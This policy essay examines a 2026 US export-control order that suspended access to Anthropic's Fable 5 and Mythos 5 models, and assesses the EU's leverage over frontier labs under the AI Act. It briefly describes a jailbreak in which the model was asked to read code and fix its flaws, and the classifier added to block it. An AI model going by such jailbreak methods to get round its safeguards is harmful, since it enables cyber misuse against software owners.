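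Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

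On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which in more than 99 per cent of cases blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so European programmers have more of these requests answered by the older model Opus 4.8.

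### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The government never published its reasons. Reuters obtained the first letter, and Kim (2026) summarises its account in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reporting that Lutnick feared military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

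Anthropic gave a much milder description the same evening. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consists of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic added that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier lab could release a new model.

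Anthropic later ran the same test on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading. If Anthropic's results are right, the order did not keep the capabilities exposed by this jailbreak from Chinese intelligence, because anyone in China could already download Kimi.

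The government could have made the better argument that a small hole in Fable 5's filters matters more because the model behind them is so strong. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But this argument is a reason not to sell Fable 5 at all, and the government let it return once Anthropic had closed one hole.

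### How using a model became an export

American law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export goods, software and technology. It can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes such a requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has done this fairly regularly for chips bound for China, usually naming particular customers. No previously known letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

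The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might serve military intelligence in a listed group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second an odd choice for an order with no geographical limit. The order also applied to people in EU countries such as Denmark.

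It is harder to say what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein argues that the law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, since the rules define the term to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. However, the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

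That leaves the use of the model. The law treats a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code. The department had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

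The department's best reply is that rivals can distil a model from its answers, so access to the service might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The comparison is legally sound but may understate the problem, because distillation has worked well enough for American labs to complain about it repeatedly.

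The legal commentaries record no court ruling that settles the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to annul the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the order, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, the department could send another such letter on the same doubtful basis.

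The order also came without published criteria, so other labs could not tell what would trigger a similar one. Just Security could not explain why the government had picked Anthropic, but noted speculation about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, using an existing holding category in the export rules.

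The United States made no exception for its allies. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, had given eighteen close allies preferential access, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. When Downing Street asked for a British exemption in June 2026, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also had to take its case to the White House, because Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

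### What customers lost, and what their contracts gave them

European customers lost access to Fable 5, which they had been able to buy since Tuesday. They could still use Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best widely available model the week before, and everything else the company sold. Firms that had just begun testing Fable 5 could go back to what they had been using.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses which had already built the models into live processes stopped in the middle of their work. A company could also depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it, if its software automatically picked the newest Claude model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, therefore told them to search their internal tools for anything that called either model, including under another name. It also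 told them to check, before sending the work to Opus 4.8, whether promises to their own customers, data rules or industry regulations required a fresh review. A bank that must validate each model before using it cannot switch immediately, even to another model from the same supplier.

Customers usually had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the usual plans for supplier risk deal with a provider's failures, such as a crash or a bankruptcy, whereas the law required this withdrawal and the provider could not fix it. No contract clause could have kept Fable 5 running on the evening of June 12, but a firm could still ask for useful terms in its next contract, such as a refund of prepaid fees or a promise to keep the previous model available for a year.

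The same order would do more damage now, because firms have had since July to build products on Fable 5 and its successors. An order that covered all of a lab's models would also leave them no older model to fall back on.

### Who in Europe had Mythos

Europe had less access to Mythos before the order than the protests suggested. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave a preview version to about 50 organisations, mostly American. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that no European bank was on the list. The British AI Security Institute could test the model, but the European Commission had been asking for access since April, and Spanish officials called the talks deadlocked.

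Early in June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on May 29. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who confirmed in early June that the agency could not yet use the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make access secure. One issue, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much of the EU's systems the American company would be able to see. ENISA therefore most likely lost only an offer of access on June 12, although several accounts of the suspension say that the EU had access and lost it.

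| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | European bodies |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | About 50 organisations, mostly American | The British institute could test it; no European bank had it |
| Early June | About 150 more, after security checks | ENISA had an offer but no access |
| June 12 to 26 | No customer could use Mythos 5 | Britain asked for an exemption and failed; the EU negotiated with Washington |
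| From June 26 | Approved American organisations | Anthropic was still seeking approval for partners abroad |
| September | About 200 organisations in the programme | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 |

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the British institute, according to an insider. Washington caused only part of the delay, since Anthropic and the Commission also spent months arguing over the scope of access. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

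### Was Europe the target?

Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who is challenging the EU–US data agreement in court, called the suspension a clear case of a "kill switch". The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit in Evian that week that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

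Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He points out that the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, Americans included. When Anthropic refused, the government needed a legal power it could use that day. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export control was available, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans, which on this reading is why the order mentioned foreigners.

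Christakis is probably right about June 12, but the argument is weaker for June 26, when the US government could choose who would get Mythos 5 back first and chose American organisations. Even then, it did not restrict access by individual nationality, since the partners' foreign employees could use the model too. A hospital in Lyon had to wait because it was not an approved American organisation, which no quirk of the statute explains.

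A firm that depends on the model loses the same service whether the US government means to hurt Europe or has forgotten about it. The motive matters more to diplomats, because a government that did not intend the harm may agree to avoid it next time.

### How often might it happen?

The case proves that an American agency can withdraw a frontier model worldwide within hours, without notice. It is very weak evidence of how often that will happen. There has been one such order in the roughly 3.75 years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If orders arrive at random, at a steady yearly rate, the usual 95 per cent range for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 3.75 gives a rate anywhere from one order in 150 years to three every two years. The insurer in Cologne would break even at a yearly chance of 42 per cent, which is well inside that range, so it cannot decide which model to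 buy from the record alone.

A steady rate is also a doubtful assumption, because models are getting better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski write that until 2025 attackers used language models mostly as assistants, for example to improve phishing messages. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Anthropic believes the Chinese state backed the group. Governments therefore have more reason to intervene now than in 2023. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order asking labs to submit their models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. If the US government checks models before release, sudden shutdowns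 may become rarer and delays common. The insurer's calculation would not include delays, because they don't interrupt anyone's work. But a European company could spend weeks competing against American ones that already had the new model.

### What GPS and encryption suggest

Like Huxiu, Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. They point out that the United States could still deny GPS in a crisis even after it stopped degrading the signal. That possibility was enough for Russia to revive GLONASS, China to build BeiDou and Europe to pay for Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europeans did not rely on an American promise despite decades of alliance, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a promise about AI would be worth even less, because the models belong to private companies that must obey their home government whatever they have told their customers.

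The comparison with Galileo, if anything, understates the danger that justifies a European alternative, since Washington has now actually cut off the models. But a European model is currently a less effective backup than Galileo. A phone can use GPS and Galileo at the same time, so its owner never notices if one drops out. A firm that changes models has to test its prompts and software again, and the European model it changes to is currently much weaker than the one it lost.

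The other precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 Washington had largely given up. Open-weight models could undermine controls on AI in the same way, though more slowly. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how, within days of the order, Zhipu marketed its GLM-5.2 on borderless access, while the Japanese lab Sakana promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. But while a copy of encryption software worked as well abroad as in the United States, nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5, and Epoch AI estimates that an open model of equal ability takes some months to appear.

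### Washington as the safety regulator

The US government, which had campaigned against regulating AI, stopped a frontier model on safety grounds. The EU has a law for this purpose, the AI Act, but could not have done the same, because the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models began only on August 2, seven weeks later. Christakis sees some irony in the European outrage, because the order was in substance an act of AI safety enforcement, and European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning of that kind.

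The letter was poor enforcement in several ways. The evidence was secret. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a French engineer defending a power grid. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might have kept away some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. The British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Chatham House warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

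But the order did change what Anthropic did. According to Sacks, an earlier request had failed. Under the order, the company trained a new classifier in about two weeks and added it to the product it sells everywhere, so a safety decision prompted by Washington now affects European users too. Anthropic also promised American agencies expanded early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and a significant amount of computing power for the government's research. It made no comparable promise to the EU when it announced the model's return.

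Anthropic does not object to governments having this power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the state should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group through which allies would share in such decisions. It argues that Washington needs its allies because the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain. That dependence did not help Britain when it asked for an exemption in June, because the service already ran on chips in American hands and Washington needed only Anthropic's cooperation to switch it off.

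## Whether a dependent market can set safety rules

A single letter from Washington got Anthropic to change a model it sells worldwide. The EU hopes to use legislation to change how frontier labs handle safety, and its laws have changed foreign companies' practices before. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a study in which 58 per cent of popular websites let American visitors both delete their data and take it elsewhere, two rights that come from the GDPR. Europe had no rival to Google or Facebook when it passed that law, so depending on foreign companies did not stop it from regulating them. Frontier models may be a harder case, because a lab might lose less by leaving Europe than Google would have, and its departure might hurt European firms more.

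### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect." In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other countries. She calls it the de facto effect when companies apply an EU rule everywhere, and the de jure effect when other governments copy the rule, sometimes because their own companies already comply with it and lobby for the same rule at home.

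Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions for the effect, all of which must hold:

- The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- The regulator has institutions that can write and enforce rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Investors can shift their money to another country when rules tighten, but consumers stay where they live.
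- Splitting the product by region costs too much, for technical, legal or economic reasons.

Siegmann and Anderljung turn this into two decisions. A company first decides whether the European market is still worth serving under the new rule. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or to keep a second version for the rest of the world. By then it has already paid the one-off costs of complying, so only the further costs count. It will sell one version everywhere if

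D > (Rₙ − R꜀) + V

D is the cost of building and maintaining a second version. Rₙ and R꜀ are the company's revenue outside Europe with the non-compliant and the compliant version, and V is the running cost of complying outside Europe.

Suppose an EU rule forces a lab to change the data it trains on. Training a second model for other markets would cost €300 million, while selling the European version there would cost €100 million in lost sales and €20 million in running costs. The lab would therefore sell the European version everywhere. Now suppose another rule requires only a filter, which the lab can switch on for European accounts alone at a cost of €1 million. If using the filter elsewhere would lose the lab €5 million in sales, the lab would use it only in Europe.

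### The conditions applied to frontier labs

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated Europe's share of the world AI market in three ways. Europeans accounted for about $17 billion, or 20 per cent, of the $85 billion the world spent on AI in 2021. The Commission assumed 22 per cent, the same as for software. The EU's share of world output suggested at least 15 per cent. These figures are old and cover every kind of AI, so they are only a rough guide to what the frontier labs earn in Europe. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in half a year. At 15 to 22 per cent, European customers would have paid $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion of that. A company about to sell shares to the public would find it awkward to give up so much revenue.

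The EU also has the institutions to enforce its rules, though they can be slow. Siegmann and Anderljung count 91 fines in the GDPR's first year and 990 penalties by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million for Amazon. But the law made the Irish regulator mainly responsible for Google and Facebook, and a civil liberties group found in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The AI Act avoids that bottleneck because the Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models itself. Enforcement of the Act is more likely to suffer from a lack of expertise, because the people who know a frontier model best work for the lab, and few outside evaluators have the skills to check what they report.

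It is less clear that the EU's rules are strict. An EU rule changes conduct abroad only if it requires something other countries do not. The AI Act requires more tests and documents, but the Code of Practice lets each company choose how much risk it accepts. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds the Act procedural and open-ended, and expects the EU to learn from other regulators about as much as they learn from it. He draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try their own rules and copy what works. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. They did not foresee that the Commerce Department could impose a much stricter demand on two models without a new law.

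Most buyers meet Bradford's condition that they will not move away to escape a rule. A hospital in Lyon, for example, will not relocate because regulation makes its AI model more expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the Brussels effect is stronger when buyers have few substitutes, because they will pay a little more rather than go without, which lets the seller recover its compliance costs and stay in the market. In 2022 they expected the substitute for an AI product to be human labour or ordinary software, but today it is usually another model. By their reasoning, a longer American lead should strengthen the EU's hold on the labs, because European customers would have fewer good substitutes and would accept the cost of regulation. People who worry about dependence conclude that a longer lead would weaken that hold.

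### Duties that a lab can confine to Europe

Whether a lab can split its product by region depends on what the rule requires. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a company pays for nearly everything twice if the versions have to diverge early, for instance at the choice of training data, but needs only a small change if they can diverge late. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe after the rules on driver assistance changed there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

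| Duty | What the lab has to do | Could it do this for Europe alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect copyright in training | Choose the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Evaluate the trained model | Hardly, since the results hold for the same model everywhere |
| Protect the weights | Secure every copy against theft | No, because a thief would go for the least protected copy |
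| Reduce a risk that the tests revealed | Retrain the model, or filter requests and answers | Not if it retrains, easily if it filters |
| Report serious incidents | Watch for misuse and tell the AI Office | The report yes, the monitoring behind it hardly |
| Meet a rule about one feature | Change the feature or switch it off | Easily |

The case for the Brussels effect is strongest for evaluation. If a test run for the AI Office finds that a model has dangerous knowledge of pathogens, the finding also applies to the model that Americans use. The lab then has a written record of the danger and would find it hard to explain in an American court why it did nothing.

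A developer can respond differently in different markets, for example by adding a filter only for European accounts, or by withholding the model from Europe and selling it everywhere else. Bradford cites mergers as a case where companies cannot do this. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a veto from Brussels stops a merger worldwide. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot prevent its release in the United States.

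A filter applied only to European accounts would also do little to protect Europeans from a biological weapon or a cyberattack, because the attacker could use an account from anywhere. To protect Europeans from such misuse, labs would have to follow the EU's rule everywhere. The EU therefore needs the Brussels effect more for safety than it did for privacy, since the GDPR protects Europeans' data even if a company treats everyone else's badly.

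Concern for their reputation may lead companies to apply EU safety rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Nestlé was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism because their own employees protest. Because there are only a few frontier labs, they could also agree on a common standard without any of them falling behind. Google and Facebook did this when they applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide.

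Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted that the Act would have a real but limited effect beyond Europe. As Crum summarises his view, companies will differ widely in how far they can separate their European business from the rest, and some will succeed in pushing back against strict application. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act follows the model of product safety law, which is too narrow to protect fundamental rights, and that countries copying the Act would copy this flaw.

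Company disclosures offer an early but weak sign of the Act's reach. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those that mention the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). However, many of these companies sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway, and a company can mention a law without changing anything it does outside Europe.

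Even an EU duty that spreads worldwide may change little, because the labs were already testing their models. Anthropic had the British institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the Commission could enforce anything. The EU should get credit only for what its rules add, such as tests a lab would otherwise have skipped or a deadline it would have missed.

### How dependence weakens a threat

Writers who worry about dependence doubt that the EU can force a lab to act against its wishes. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* warns that countries building American models into their economies will have to accept Washington's decisions unless they gain some leverage. A post on the forum LessWrong, *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, puts the American share of EU spending on business software at 80 per cent and treats AI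 as another case of dependence that regulation cannot fix.

Suppose a lab refuses to follow a safety rule and the Commission threatens to exclude its model. The threat is credible only if Europe would lose less by excluding the model than by letting the lab ignore the rule. Even then, the lab will comply only if it would lose less by complying than by leaving the European market. The EU has leverage when both conditions hold, and a wider capability gap affects the first.

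In the earlier law firm example, the second-best model saved €70 on each contract and cost €10, so the firm kept €60. If the best model saves €100 and costs €20, the firm keeps €80. Excluding the best model would then cost the firm €20 a contract, or €20 million across a million contracts. If the Commission believes that leaving the lab unpunished would do €30 million of harm, it has good reason to carry out its threat of exclusion. But if the second-best model falls behind and saves only €40, the firm keeps only €30 with it. Exclusion would then cost €50 million, more than the harm it is meant to prevent, and a lab that can work this out has little reason to fear it.

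A lab can undo this advantage by charging too much. At €65 a contract, the firm would keep only €35 with the best model, and exclusion would cost Europe €5 million. So Europe depends most on a model that is both far ahead and cheap.

The harm to European firms from excluding a model depends on how far it is ahead of the best one left on the market. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's general index, so the Commission could exclude Anthropic or OpenAI and leave most firms nearly as well off, apart from the cost of switching. Excluding both would leave Google and the other makers, and excluding every American lab would leave European firms with a Chinese model that is well behind. The threat of exclusion is therefore strong against one lab that refuses while the others comply, but weak against all of them together. The labs are few enough that they could agree either to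 comply or to refuse.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* expected the economic harm from losing Fable 5 to be small in the short run because buyers had close substitutes. The harm would accumulate only if the cut-off lasted and the gap widened considerably, an outcome it described as unlikely in the near term. The German Marshall Fund mentions reports that Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does.

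Those substitutes help Europe to bargain, but they weaken the case for carrying out the threat. If the Commission excluded an American model over poor safety and its users moved to Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests, Europe could end up less safe than before. A Commission that cares about safety has to weigh this risk before excluding a model, and the lab knows it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario that would ease the problem, in which the makers of open models gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputation and market access. Europe would encourage this by using its trade leverage and the size of its market.

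### Fines and the option of leaving

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover instead of excluding the model. A fine is a more credible threat than exclusion because European customers keep the model while the lab pays. But a lab that expects more fines can threaten to leave, which deters the Commission because European customers would lose the model, as they would under exclusion.

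How likely this is depends on what the lab would lose. Suppose it earns $65 billion a year, about Anthropic's annualised revenue in August, and 18 per cent of that, or $11.7 billion, comes from Europe.

| What the lab does | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Extra tests, staff and documents | $0.1 billion |
| Pays the largest possible fine every year | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue | $1.95 billion |
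| Leaves, and its processors stand idle | It made 50 cents of profit on each European dollar | $5.85 billion |
| Leaves, and other customers are waiting | It sells the freed capacity for 5 per cent less | $0.6 billion |

If the lab had idle processors, it would rather pay the largest fine every year than leave the EU market, but if other customers were waiting for that capacity, it would rather leave. Google's position in 2018 was different from a frontier lab's because each additional European search cost it almost nothing and no other customers were waiting for the capacity, so leaving would have lost it nearly all its European profit. Juijn's forecast of scarce computing therefore matters more to the EU's leverage than the labs' exact European revenue does.

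Complying is the cheapest choice in every row because the assumed cost of compliance is so low. A real lab may estimate a higher cost, since a rule can also delay its releases. If a new model brings in a tenth of the lab's revenue and a rule delays it by three months, the delay would cost $1.6 billion worldwide or about $0.3 billion in Europe alone. The lab would probably delay the model only in Europe. On these assumptions, the EU can impose cheap duties despite its dependence, but dependence limits how expensive a duty can become before the lab complies only in Europe or leaves the market.

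### What companies have held back from Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the best record of such decisions. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU.

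The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and features that handle images, sound or video ran into more trouble than text features. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the EU enforced its version more aggressively and was slower to explain how it applied to language models. This may account for much of the difference of four percentage points, or about 15 releases in eight years.

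The highest-ranked model was late to reach Europe only once, when Anthropic brought Claude 3 Opus to its European web app after 71 days. Even then, programmers in the EU could use the model through its API from the first day. Delays also became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU.

This is good evidence that strict rules have not driven the labs away, and that the labs found ways to comply with the GDPR that were acceptable to them. It is much weaker evidence about the AI Act. The report finds no strong evidence that the Act delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The labs have not shown how they would respond to a fine for poor safety work.

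A dispute in June shows that both Apple and the European Commission were prepared to let Europeans go without a new AI product. Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that runs on Google's technology, but said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that Apple said the law would give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to phase in a solution over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that EU law was "non-negotiable". Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*,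 adds that Apple gave no date for a European launch.

The Commission did not yield even after Apple carried out the threat that a frontier lab might make. The bargaining argument can explain this. Europeans without Siri AI can use ChatGPT or Gemini on the same phone, so Europe lost little by holding firm. The Commission might act differently if a lab withdrew a model that thousands of firms had built into their products.

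Regnier's answer also points to a legal constraint that the bargaining argument leaves out. Officials who apply a law cannot simply waive it, even when conceding would do less damage, and a negotiator with no authority to concede is harder to pressure. The Commission still has some discretion, since it chooses which cases to open and how large a fine to impose, and the EU's lawmakers can always change the law.

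### Pressure from Washington and from European firms

Crum writes in The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* that the GDPR marked the high point of the Brussels Effect, after which Washington came to see Brussels as a hostile regulator that targets American companies. Since Donald Trump's re-election, Crum writes, the American government has closely identified with the interests of its technology companies and made resistance to the EU's digital rules and penalties a prominent part of its message to Europe.

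US demands have become specific. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that US Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, blamed the Digital Markets Act for 90 per cent of the problems in US-EU cooperation on AI.

Trade pressure makes enforcement more expensive for Europe regardless of how good the models are. If a fine on OpenAI brought a tariff on German cars, the Commission would have to weigh the harm to carmakers, even if every European firm could replace GPT immediately. A capable European model would reduce the harm from losing access to foreign models, but it would not protect carmakers from the tariff.

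European companies have also asked for relief. According to Crum, signals from European firms and politicians, together with the American pressure, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act in 2025. In November that year, the Commission proposed delaying part of the Act after large technology companies had pushed back. World Commerce Review notes that the outside pressure had support among member states and inside the Commission. It concludes that public sources cannot show how much of the delay was due to foreign pressure and how much to real difficulties in applying the rules.

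The delay seems better explained by a wish to ease European firms' compliance costs than by fear of losing American models. It concerned the Act's duties for high-risk uses, which fall largely on the companies that build or use applications, many of them European. The Commission's power over the frontier labs still began in August, as planned, whereas one would expect the Commission to have spared the labs first if losing their models had been its main fear. Still, the labs may not have needed to push for a delay, since their duties were cheaper to meet and most had signed up to the Code.

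### One safety report for many regulators

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a way for Europe to gain influence without threatening anyone. He argues that the EU's 450 million consumers will matter most if its compliance documents become the cheapest way for a lab to satisfy regulators everywhere. He sees the Act's tests, documents and incident reports as one process, because the documents let other people check the tests and the incidents show what the tests missed.

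He gives the example of a lab's compliance team preparing its first safety report for the AI Office. A standard summary would state which version of the model the lab tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to bring out dangerous abilities, which statistical tests they ran and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the testing was enough without repeating it. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and the team will have to prepare five packages.

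Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish such a template before enforcement began in August, and to set minimum conditions for outside evaluators, who are scarce. He would have an international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, agree on what every report must contain. The members would not have to agree on how safe a model must be. Researchers could keep using different tests, which he thinks is useful because different methods reveal different risks.

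Christoph wants to lower the lab's cost of complying instead of raising its cost of refusing. This works however large the capability gap is, because it gives the lab less reason to leave and doesn't require Europe to show that it could do without the model.

The savings are small for a frontier lab, though. If each package cost $2 million, four fewer would save $8 million, about an hour's revenue for Anthropic. Delays may matter more, since five governments that each wanted their own tests could hold up a release for weeks. The savings would matter more to a smaller maker such as Mistral, or to a country that cannot afford its own evaluators.

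A common report also changes what a lab writes down more than what it does, since the lab could honestly state, in the approved format, that it accepts a high level of risk. The report would still be useful if it reached a government with more power over the lab than the EU has, which for most frontier labs is the US government. But Christoph expects his approach to work best with countries that import AI, and says that countries with their own industrial ambitions may prefer a domestic system even if it costs more.

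## What the labs have done under the AI Act

Frontier labs have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2, 2026. The labs have neither ignored the Act nor left the European market, as they could have done if Europe's dependence on their models had made the Act ineffective. This may mean that the EU has leverage over them, or only that the Act requires little they weren't already doing. Telling which requires checking whether each change in a lab's practice would have happened without the Act.

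### What the safety chapter requires

Most of the leading labs have chosen to comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk. Each of these makers must write a company-wide safety and security framework that explains how it assesses risks, what levels of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The maker must define those levels by measurable abilities of the model.

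Before each major release, the company lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm and writes scenarios for how each might unfold. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. If an estimate exceeds the company's own limit, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It sends the AI Office a model report explaining the outcome at release or shortly after. It must also secure the model's weights, report serious incidents and, in some circumstances, bring in outside evaluators.

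The public sees little of this. According to CSET, a company has to publish summaries only when its model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and then only as far as they help assess or reduce that risk. A lab could therefore have greatly improved its testing because of the Act without anyone outside the AI Office knowing.

CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond what companies were doing in July 2025, when almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes it mainly as giving legal weight to norms that governments and labs had already accepted. This is a more modest claim for the Code than CSET's, although Prović works at the AI Office. Anthropic similarly said that the Code's frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published nearly two years earlier. Both accounts can be right if the leading labs already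 had the kind of document the Code requires but had set only vague limits on risk in it.

### What the Commission can do

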